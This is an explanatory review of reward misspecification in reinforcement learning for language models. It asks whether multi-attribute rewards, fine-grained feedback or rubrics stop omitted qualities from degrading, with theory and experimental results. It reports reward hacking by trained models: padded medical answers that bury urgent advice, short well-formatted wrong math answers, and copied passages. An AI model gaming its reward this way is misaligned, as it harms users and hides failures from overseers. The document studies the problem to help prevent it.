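# Does adding reward dimensions or fine-grained feedback stop the decline of qualities the reward leaves out?

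## The question and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, called the reward, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. The reward nearly always leaves out part of what people care about, and a model trained hard on it can get worse at that part. Developers now try to fix this by scoring more, using separate scores for separate qualities, human feedback that marks individual faults, and long checklists. It is far from clear whether any of these methods ends the problem or just moves it elsewhere.

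In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of checklist rewards, researchers trained a small language model on lists of clinical criteria and then tested it on the message "My baby has a fever." The model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for this message, which the researchers had not used in training. The first requires an answer to recommend care with enough urgency and keep the emergency referral short and direct. The second requires it to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or else give advice for each likely situation. On a different prompt, a model with the same kind of training wrote 2,165 characters before telling the user to call 911.

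One of the training checklists in the same study shows how training could produce this. It is for a message from a user who has been in a car accident and has neck and abdominal pain, and it has 32 criteria whose weights add up to 233. Listing concrete urgent warning signs is worth 10 points. Stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury is worth 7. Those two easy remarks together earn 15 points, more than the warning signs. No criterion forbids burying the decision that matters under everything else.

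### How a reward trains a model

The policy is the model being trained. It samples several answers to a prompt, and either a reward model or a judge scores them. A reward model has learned from human judgements, often comparisons between pairs of answers, to give an answer a numerical score. A judge is a language model that reads an answer and decides whether it meets a stated criterion. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

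Many of the recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with one another. For each answer it computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

and raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage while lowering that of the others. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 answers per question; the medical study sampled eight. Since only differences within the group count, a criterion that all eight answers meet, or that all eight miss, has no influence on which of them training favours. It could carry half the weight in the checklist and this would still be true.

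Often there is also a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets the size of the charge. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, which limits the damage a bad reward can do and also limits what a good one can teach. The medical study ran its main experiments with no KL penalty at all.

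### What the reward scores and what people want

Most of the terms for the gap between the two come from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). An attribute is one quality of an outcome or an answer that people care about, such as accuracy or brevity. True utility is how good the outcome is by everything people care about. The proxy reward is the score that training raises as a stand-in for true utility. An omitted attribute (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "unmentioned") is one that the proxy reward does not score, and coverage is how many attributes it does score.

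Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four. The designers build their proxy reward from revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality. Diversity and well-being become omitted attributes, well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions any such omission eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had never started.

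### Three ways to widen a reward

A multi-objective reward model scores several attributes separately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) contrasts this with the ordinary reward model, which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and gives each answer a single score. With separate scores, a developer can at least see that an answer did well on correctness and badly on verbosity.

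Fine-grained feedback is human feedback that identifies the location and type of each fault in an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with false or unverifiable facts, and information missing from the answer as a whole, then trained one reward model for each type of fault. In their example, a sentence claiming that water takes longer to boil at high altitude gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. Locating a fault makes the feedback more precise, but only the separate fault types add attributes to the reward.

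A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, against which a judge checks the answer. The car-accident checklist is one. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. Criteria for things the answer should avoid have negative weights. Several criteria can measure the same attribute, so a rubric with thirty-two criteria may cover fewer attributes. If most of the criteria check whether the answer mentions something, the rubric mainly measures completeness.

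A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treats all of these as versions of one remedy. In their account, a rich human objective is reduced to a simple score, many behaviours get the same score, and training finds the bad ones among them. Scoring more qualities separately should leave fewer bad behaviours that score as well as good ones.

Training still needs a single number for each answer or each sentence. The rule that combines several scores into that number is called the aggregation, and in most of this work it is a weighted sum.

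### Omission, misjudgement and bad combination

A model trained on a widened reward can still get worse for at least three reasons, and adding criteria directly addresses only one of them.

The list may omit something, and this is hard to avoid even with care. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is much easier to list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain than all the ways it could become bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false.

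The judge may also misapply a criterion that is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues isolated this error by having a panel of three stronger models re-mark the same answers against the same rubric, so that any difference came from the judging. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one, agreed on 92.1%. The judges typically erred by giving credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. A policy trained on these judgments will drift towards answers that earn mistaken credit.

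The scores may also be complete and correct but combine badly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer, the required format, and keeping to a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three available points. Accuracy was rewarded, and a final answer is hard to misjudge, but the sum gave a wrong answer with good format and length more than a correct answer that lacked both. GRPO then makes recovery harder, because once nearly all the sampled answers are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct one to compare them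 with.

Researchers disagree about which of these explains cases like the fever answer. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their medical experiments and attributed it to what the rubrics leave unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes such cases mainly to the weighted sum. The dispute matters in practice because extra criteria can repair an omission, but they also give a lenient judge more chances to err and let a response collect more easy points in a weighted sum.

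### Why the damage needs a separate test

An omitted attribute contributes nothing to the proxy reward. Two answers that meet the same criteria get the same reward, even if one is concise and the other is padded with errors that no criterion mentions. A developer who watches the reward during training will therefore see the same rising curve whether the omitted attributes hold steady or collapse. A collapse shows only under held-out evaluation, which means judging the trained model on criteria, or by judges, that played no part in its reward.

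The problems a test can find depend on what the developer holds out. A new judge using the old rubric can catch misjudgements but will miss qualities the rubric leaves out. To catch those omissions, the evaluator needs different criteria, such as the physicians' two for the feverish baby, or no rubric at all. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare whole answers both with and without the rubric, and in their medical experiments the two kinds of judging favoured opposite models.

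The answers used to test a reward matter as much as the criteria. Developers commonly test a corrected reward on a fixed collection of answers written by other models, but a policy trained on that reward may write quite different answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed on such a collection can distinguish a reward whose fault is gone from one whose fault has moved to another quality, even if the evaluator has access to the true reward. They recommend testing on answers from the newly trained policy and tracking qualities that the correction did not target. They examined 30 published works on removing biases from preference-based training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the fault had moved. This is a serious gap in the literature on widened rewards, and a reason to read claims of success with some care.

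Held-out evaluation doesn't measure true utility either, because it covers only the qualities someone thought to check, and the checker is usually another language model. In the medical study, the held-out judge scored 0.62 on agreement with physicians (balanced F1, where 1 is perfect), and the average physician scored 0.65. The judge was close to human level, but the physicians' score means that they often disagree with one another about whether an answer meets a criterion.

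### Three predictions about scoring one more attribute

Suppose a developer trains a policy on an incomplete proxy reward, then adds one omitted attribute to the reward and trains again from the same starting model. There are three views of what should happen, which differ on where the damage will be afterwards.

On the coverage view, scoring another attribute should reduce the decline of qualities the reward leaves out. The newly scored attribute should stop falling, the attributes still omitted should do no worse than before, and held-out evaluation should improve. Further additions should help again. Most of the practical work is based on this expectation, and Wang and colleagues' survey makes the general claim that richer and more explicit scores narrow the loopholes open to the policy.

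On the displacement view, too, the newly scored attribute will recover, but the failure will turn up in an attribute that is still unscored. When Lamparth and colleagues trained with a length penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained without the penalty. The displacement view is right about a given case only if some omitted attribute falls further under the wider reward than it did under the narrower one. Showing that the wider reward leaves some faults in place isn't enough, because everyone expects that.

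The trade-off view concerns damage to attributes that the reward does score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a proxy reward that scores every attribute but weighs them differently from true utility, which might be called a trade-off proxy. In its simplest example, people value 2a + b and the proxy reward is a + 2b. Suppose a and b have to share a budget of 10. People would spend it all on a, for a true utility of 20. The proxy reward is highest when it all goes to b, which gives a true utility of 10, the lowest possible from spending the full budget, even though the proxy scores both attributes. On this view, adding an attribute to the reward can itself cause harm, if the new attribute is easier to raise than one already scored and its gains offset the other's losses in the sum. The sign of this harm is a scored attribute that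 falls while the total reward rises, as accuracy did in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. A developer could see this in the training records if the records keep each score separate.

These views can each be right about different experiments, or about different parts of the same one. For example, a reward that covers more qualities might reduce the total damage while shifting some of what remains to a quality nobody has listed yet.

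## What the theory of incomplete rewards predicts when attributes are added

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment, where a worker has several duties and the employer can measure performance on only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach what the tests cover, and preferred a fixed wage.

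Who is right depends on how the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's effort. Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which tests measure, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which they don't. This effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). If the school slightly raises the pay for basic skills, Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations imply that t₂ changes at the rate

−C₁₂ ÷ (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

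C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort. The denominator is positive, so the direction of the effect depends on the sign of C₁₂. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for basic skills reduces the unmeasured teaching of higher-order thinking. If it is negative, the tasks are complements, and paying for basic skills improves that teaching too.

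Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive. In another of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these. For a fixed wage, the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all of that work into punctuality, so the homeowner does better to offer no bonus. For reward design, this implies that adding a valid score for something people want can make the outcome worse.

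Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this lesson to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, calling misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Contracts have gaps because drafters can't foresee every circumstance, careful drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Reward designers have much the same difficulties. For a self-driving car, for instance, it is fairly easy to reward a fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward making room for other drivers. The designer may have to reduce the reward for fast arrival so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving has any effect.

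They also point out that law and custom fill in what human contracts omit, while rewards have nothing similar. A person paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, but a robot rewarded only for carrying the boxes has no reason to avoid it.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in this economic tradition. Their model leaves out the worker's wages and tastes but keeps the incomplete measurement. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute people care about. True utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. The designer picks J of the L attributes, with J < L, and writes a proxy reward that depends only on these and rises with each.

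Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ. A cost function C(s) rises with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. In the recommender example, this function reflects users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. For a written answer, it might reflect length or the reader's patience.

The optimiser starts at some state and moves through possible states until the proxy reward reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results apply to any training algorithm strong enough to reach that maximum.

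By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute k ends above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε reduces the cost without changing the proxy reward, which doesn't include k. That frees enough budget to raise some scored attribute j by a small amount δ, which increases the proxy reward. So the supposed final state did not have the highest possible proxy reward, which is a contradiction.

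The proof holds however many attributes the designer omitted and however much people care about them. If a reward includes 99 of 100 attributes, the last one still falls to its minimum. But the proof assumes that every attribute uses up some limited resource, which is doubtful for some qualities of text. A language model doesn't obviously free up any resources by spelling badly, so there is no reason to expect spelling to collapse just because no criterion mentions it.

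Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off, since the gains in the scored attributes might be worth the losses. Theorem 2 gives a condition, called compactness, under which they are not. When a problem has this property, full optimisation of any incomplete proxy reward brings true utility to or below any chosen level, however low, if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this to hold for every such proxy and every level.

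Compactness means that, ignoring the floors, the set of feasible states that reach a given level of utility is bounded and includes its own edges, for every such level. So nobody can push the world in one direction forever and keep it both feasible and good.

The proof reuses the argument from Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the feasible states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy reward. Lowering an omitted attribute from that state and using the freed resources to raise a scored one pushes the proxy reward above that of every feasible state with utility of at least u. A strong enough optimiser must therefore end up in a state with utility below u. The floor has to be low enough that the omitted attribute can still be lowered from the starting state.

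Compactness tends to hold when each attribute gets steadily harder to raise relative to the utility it brings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example has this feature, with the sum of the squared attributes capped at 100. They ran it for every possible pair of scored attributes, and each time true utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level.

### Adding attributes one at a time

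Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't work out what happens as J grows, so here is an invented example that does not come from any of the papers. People care about four attributes, and true utility is their sum. The budget is

2^s₁ + 2^s₂ + 2^s₃ + 2^s₄ ≤ 64

so raising an attribute by one point doubles its cost. All four attributes start at 3, which gives a utility of 12 and uses 32 of the 64 units. The proxy reward is the plain sum of whichever attributes the designer scores.

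Suppose the designer scores one attribute and the floor is 0. The three omitted attributes fall to 0, where each still uses 1 unit. The scored attribute gets the remaining 61 units and rises to log₂ 61, or about 5.9. Total utility is therefore also about 5.9, less than half its starting value. The table gives true utility when the designer scores more attributes. Its second column shows an intermediate stage, where the optimiser has divided the 32 spare units evenly among the scored attributes but hasn't yet taken any from the others.

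| Attributes scored | Spare budget spent | Full optimisation, floor 0 | Full optimisation, floor −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 5.9 | −24 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 9.9 | −10 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Each added attribute raises utility in every column. With a floor of 0, scoring three attributes leaves people better off than at the start. But with a floor of −10, the same three-attribute list lowers utility from 12 to 3.2, and every incomplete list leaves people worse off than at the start. To improve on the starting point, a three-attribute list needs a floor above about −1.2, a two-attribute list needs one above 1.1, and a one-attribute list needs one above 2.1. A longer list can therefore improve on the starting point at a lower floor, but the result still depends on the floor.

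There is no tipping point either. With the low floor, the successive additions are worth 14, 13.2 and 12.8 points of utility, so adding the last attribute helps nearly as much as adding the earlier ones. Utility is 40 points below the best possible outcome before any additions, and 12.8 points below it once the reward covers three quarters of what people care about. That remaining shortfall is still large enough to make optimizing the reward a mistake.

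The second column shows that even the one-attribute reward improves the outcome if training stops before it starts reducing the omitted attributes. This may be why incomplete rewards work as well as they do in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose related remedies, in which people keep revising the proxy or the optimiser does not change the omitted attributes.

The example also shows that an attribute can fall for a good reason. The attribute scored from the beginning ends at 5.9 under the shortest list with a floor of 0, then at about 5.0, 4.4 and 4.0 as the list grows, because each addition takes resources from an attribute that was getting too much. An experimenter who sees an old score drop after adding a new one can't conclude that the addition did harm without checking overall quality.

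These improvements depend on weighting the attributes equally. If the floor is 0 and the designer gives the fourth attribute ten times the weight of the others, rewarding all the attributes gives a final result of 12.5, which is worse than the 13.2 from leaving the fourth out. Cross and colleagues study this sort of error.

At full optimisation, the attributes still missing from the list end at the same minimum whether the list is short or long. The model therefore implies persistence, meaning that the newly scored attribute recovers and the unscored ones stay as bad as before. It does not imply displacement, in which the unscored ones would get worse, because they are already at their minimum.

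### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy does harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The compactness condition is too weak because it can hold when optimising the proxy does no harm. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y, floors of 0 and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy rewards only happiness, so optimisation ends with beauty at 0 and happiness at about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases. In the second, the floor prevents a loss by stopping beauty from falling below 0, as it does for the three-attribute list in the table. Theorem 2 only describes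 what would happen if the floor were low enough, and it may not be.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can never go below some number, then every feasible state has at least that utility, including states where an attribute falls without limit. The set of feasible states with at least that utility is therefore unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth shows how odd this is by passing x + y through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, which changes the utility values but not the ranking of states. The best state is still at about (3.32, 3.32), optimizing the proxy still leads to a corner, and people still prefer the best state to the corner, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

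This second objection has some force for language models. Evaluators usually measure the quality of an answer on a bounded scale, such as the share of criteria it meets. Theorem 1 still applies to a bounded scale, but Theorem 2 doesn't. To conclude that people are worse off when the omitted attributes are at their floors, we need an argument that doesn't require utility to fall without limit.

Neth offers two conditions. One, Minimal Balance, is that in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. If this holds, Theorem 1 implies that the state with the highest proxy reward can't be one of the best states. This conclusion is modest, because a state can fall short of the best and still be a large improvement.

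Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If it holds, full optimisation leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps gain overall by trading a little significance per paper for many more papers. But if its papers currently have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing it, maximising the count will eventually make its research worse.

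The S-shaped change does not affect either condition, because both depend only on which states are best or on how states rank. They are also closer to being checkable. An evaluator can ask whether a model that was excellent on every listed criterion but as bad as possible on an unlisted one would be worse than the model before training. The answer is surely yes if the unlisted criterion is factual accuracy, but it may well be no if it is a friendly tone.

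Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for harm. Take the four-attribute example with a floor of 0 and two scored attributes. Utility falls from 12 to 9.9, but Actual Balance doesn't hold, because a state with only one attribute at its floor can reach a utility of 13.2 if the other three share the budget evenly. The harm comes from two attributes reaching their floors together. A weaker condition is enough, which is that the start is better than every possible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors. The example meets this condition, and harm still follows from Theorem 1. The weaker condition seems better for rubrics, which may miss several small qualities that matter mainly in combination.

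Neth also distinguishes two measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible utility minus the utility the proxy leads to, and actual proxy loss is the starting utility minus the utility the proxy leads to. With three attributes scored, a floor of 0 and a best possible utility of 16, the ideal loss is 2.8 and the actual loss is −1.2, meaning utility rises by 1.2. Experiments that compare a trained model only with its starting point measure something like the actual loss, so they can show an improvement even when the model falls far short of what training could have achieved.

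Neth considers requiring good results on several proxies at once, and concludes that the set can still miss whatever nobody can measure. This is correct, but the table shows how much can depend on the size of the gap. Neth also says that all these results concern the long run and imply nothing about how fast the decline comes. This seriously limits their use here, because developers stop training after a finite number of steps, often with a KL penalty.

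### When the damage moves

For displacement, some omitted attribute must still have room to fall. Partial optimisation provides it, and Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a model of it. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among N attributes, with diminishing returns on each. It follows the reward to a degree λ, between 0 and 1, and for the rest it follows the true goals, to the extent that it has internalised them. If people give attribute i the weight wᵢ and the reward gives it rᵢ, the policy behaves as though the weight were

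λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored attribute

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an omitted one

In this theory, attributes the reward omits still receive some effort because the policy puts a little weight on them. Wang and Huang prove that these attributes never receive more effort than in the ideal allocation, and that they receive less under fairly mild conditions.

They observe that fixing one kind of gaming tends to bring on another along some unmonitored dimension, and compare this to whack-a-mole. They don't derive this pattern, but it follows from their equations. When the designer scores one more attribute and changes nothing else, that attribute's effective weight goes up and it draws more effort. Because the effort budget is fixed, every other attribute gets less, including those still omitted.

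In an invented example, four attributes each have a true weight of 1, and a reward weight of 1 if the reward scores them. The effort budget is 100, λ = ½, and each attribute's quality is the square root of the effort it gets. With one attribute scored, each omitted attribute gets 14.3 units of effort. With two scored it gets 10, and with three scored the last omitted attribute gets 7.7. True utility rises from 18.9 to 19.0 and then 19.4, and reaches 20 when the reward scores all four. Adding scores therefore takes effort away from the attributes still omitted but improves the overall result. Someone who looked only at the last omitted attribute would wrongly conclude that the extra scores had made things worse.

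In the same example, a policy with no reward would divide its effort evenly and reach the full 20, because it already follows the true goals in the right proportions. Scoring one attribute lowers this to 18.9. As with the building contractor's bonus, the first score can do harm, which later scores can then repair. Real language models need training to be useful at all, so this result should carry little weight for them, but it is a good reason to include a model with no extra training in any comparison.

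Displacement also depends on how the new score enters the reward. Suppose the reward has a fixed total weight of 1, which the scored attributes share equally. Each omitted attribute then gets 14.3 units with one attribute scored, 15.4 with two and 15.8 with three. This amount rises slightly because the new score takes weight from the old ones instead of adding to the total. Rubric rewards usually divide by the total weight of the criteria, so they may behave more like this version. Whether adding a criterion reduces the unlisted qualities could therefore depend on whether the total weight is fixed, which many papers barely mention.

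Wang and Huang's inequality implies that a gap in coverage does more harm as λ grows, that is, as the policy follows the reward more closely. This contradicts their claim that wider coverage and better-internalised goals are complements, with coverage especially valuable when the policy already has good goals. The example agrees with the inequality. In the version where each score adds weight, going from one scored attribute to three raises utility by about 0.5 when λ is 0.5, and by about 5.1 (from 12.8 to 17.9) when λ is 0.9. If that is right, wider rewards should matter most in heavy training runs, where any remaining omission also does the most damage.

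Adding a score can also displace an omitted attribute that is correlated with a scored one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources. Holmstrom and Milgrom's complements are an exception, and Wang and Huang likewise note that an omitted attribute can "free-ride" on effort that the policy puts into a scored one. For example, careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so rewarding accuracy also protects coherence. If the designer then adds a score for brevity and the policy responds by reasoning less, coherence falls, even though the reward treats it the same way as before. Neth warns that such correlations can vanish under strong optimisation, because the policy finds ways to raise the scored attribute without raising the omitted one.

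Finally, the list of attributes may grow faster than anyone can score them. Wang and Huang argue that a policy with T tools has at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

dimensions of quality, since each tool needs correct use and some fraction α of the pairs can go wrong in combination. If every pair matters, ten tools give 55 dimensions and twenty give 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, coverage shrinks towards zero. The lower bound is an assumption rather than a measurement, and a single test of the final result can catch many bad combinations at once. Still, it's a reason to doubt that a list which is nearly complete for a chatbot would stay so for an agent.

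### Predictions

Together, these models imply the following for an experiment that trains one copy of a starting model on a narrow reward and another copy on a wider one.

1. The newly scored attribute should end higher under the wider reward than under the narrow one, and overall quality on held-out evaluation should improve, provided that the weights are roughly right. If the new attribute improves and overall quality gets worse, the weights or the judge are likely suspects, or the new attribute competes with something important that is still missing.

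2. Under very heavy optimisation, attributes missing from both rewards should end about equally low.

3. Under moderate optimisation, an attribute missing from both rewards should end lower under the wider one if it competes with the new attribute for effort or space, and higher if the two tend to improve together. The fall should be smaller, and may turn into a rise, when the new score takes weight from the old ones instead of adding to the total.

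4. As training continues on any incomplete reward, held-out quality should often rise first and then fall, while the reward keeps rising. A wider reward should reach a higher peak. An experiment that stops before the peak can't distinguish a safe reward from an unsafe one.

5. The harm should depend on how far the missing attributes can fall and how much people mind, and not just on how many there are. Ten extra criteria about completeness should protect less than one about an unlisted quality such as factual accuracy, if accuracy is what the policy is sacrificing.

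6. Reducing or removing the weight of an easily measured attribute should sometimes improve the result, even though people want that attribute. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's most surprising implication, and a simple "more coverage is better" view would not lead anyone to test it.

7. An attribute that the narrow reward already scored may end lower under the wider reward. This counts as damage only if overall quality falls too, or if the attribute drops below the level that people would choose.

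8. The same base model should get worse on unscored qualities as it gains more tools, if the scoring stays the same. Wang and Huang propose this test themselves, with the number of tools as the only thing that varies.

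## Evidence for separate rewards: fine-grained feedback and multi-attribute reward models

The best evidence for scoring qualities separately comes from a question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained a model on three rewards, then repeated the training with each reward left out in turn. Comparing these runs shows directly what happens to a quality when no reward scores it.

### How fine-grained rewards work

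The questions were factual but ambiguous, and the model had to answer them from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 examples. Annotators then marked the faults in the fine-tuned model's answers to about 3,350 other questions.

Each of the three types of fault has its own reward model, and each model scores a different length of text. The relevance model, which also penalises repetition, scores every sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons). The factuality model scores every sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. Wu and colleagues chose these lengths because annotators rarely agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sub-sentence or sentence contained it.

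The relevance and factuality models give a stretch of text +1 if they predict no fault in it and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers in which one left out less than the other, and its score has no fixed range.

The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict how much reward is still to come. Each score counts at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text it covers, so the algorithm gets a fairly precise signal about which words earned it. The reward at a token is

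sum of (weight × score) for every stretch of text that ends there − β × log(policy's probability of the token ÷ starting model's probability)

where the last term is the KL penalty, applied token by token. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Under these weights, a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, so padding a response with one raises the reward by 0.2 before the KL penalty. This small gain explains much of what happened when Wu and colleagues changed the rewards.

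### Three rewards against one preference reward

The same annotators also compared pairs of answers for overall quality, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on those preferences. The policy trained on it made fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers became less relevant and more repetitive. By the automatic scores, the share of sub-sentences without a relevance fault fell from 51.3% to 48.2%. Training with three separate rewards kept that share at 51.3% and raised the share of sentences without a factual error from 74.9% to 81.6%, compared with 78.1% under the preference reward.

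Human evaluators compared answers to 200 test questions. On completeness, they favoured the three-reward policy in 19.5% of cases and the preference policy in 9.5%, and called the rest ties. On overall quality, the margin was narrower, at 30.5% to 24.5%. If that is also out of 200, the counts are 61 and 49, a gap that chance could easily produce. The separate rewards reduced the faults they penalised, but there is only weak evidence that they improved the answers overall.

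This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of covering more qualities. A human preference can reflect anything the annotator notices, so in principle the single reward left nothing out. Its main weakness was inaccuracy. The preference model picked the answer people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its own pairs. Annotators also agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better. The separate rewards may have worked better largely because they were easier to learn.

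Feedback that locates faults helps even when it scores no additional qualities. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using either one score for the whole text or a score for each sentence based on how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far. Toxicity (the worst of four samples, averaged over prompts) fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores. Neither reward scored fluency. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is lower for more natural text, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with whole-text scores but only to 9.77 with sentence scores, although the whole-text run had the larger KL penalty. A more precise score for one quality can therefore reduce the damage to another that isn't scored. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility because it assumes perfect measurement.

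### Leaving out one reward at a time

The table shows the question-answering policy's scores on the development questions, averaged over three runs. Relevance is the share of sub-sentences with no predicted fault, and factuality is the share of sentences with no predicted fault. Rouge measures how much the wording overlaps with a human-written answer, and no reward included it.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
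|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance reward, relevance fell by more than half. Nothing offset the 0.5 points for each true sentence, so the policy copied long stretches of the passages and its answers nearly doubled in length. In one answer about the wreck of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it described the salvage at length and then gave the total cost twice. The damage might have been worse if training had not capped answers at 200 tokens.

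Leaving out the factuality reward lowered factuality from 0.735 to 0.640. Without a reward for adding true sentences, the policy answered directly instead of drawing on the passages, and it invented more. In the same example, it said raising the ship cost $2 billion, but the passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Completeness also fell well below its starting level, although the reward still scored it. This fits the trade-off view, with the gain in relevance outweighing the loss of completeness.

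When the completeness reward was left out, completeness still rose from 0.065 to 0.123, though less than with all three rewards. This is probably because the factuality reward encouraged the policy to use the passages, which also made answers more complete. Holmstrom and Milgrom would call these two qualities complements. Each of the three scores is lower without its own reward than with the full reward, which Wu and colleagues describe as a dramatic drop. But only relevance and factuality fall below the starting model, so leaving a quality out of the reward doesn't always make it worse.

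Comparing the two-reward runs with the three-reward run in the same table shows what happens when a developer adds a reward. Whichever reward was added last, the quality it measures improved, and so did Rouge. Adding the relevance reward raised Rouge by 5.8 points, adding factuality raised it by 1.1, and adding completeness raised it by 0.7. Some other scores fell, as the theory predicts. For instance, completeness dropped from 0.742 to 0.266 when the relevance reward was added, but the higher score came from copying, so few readers would consider the drop a loss.

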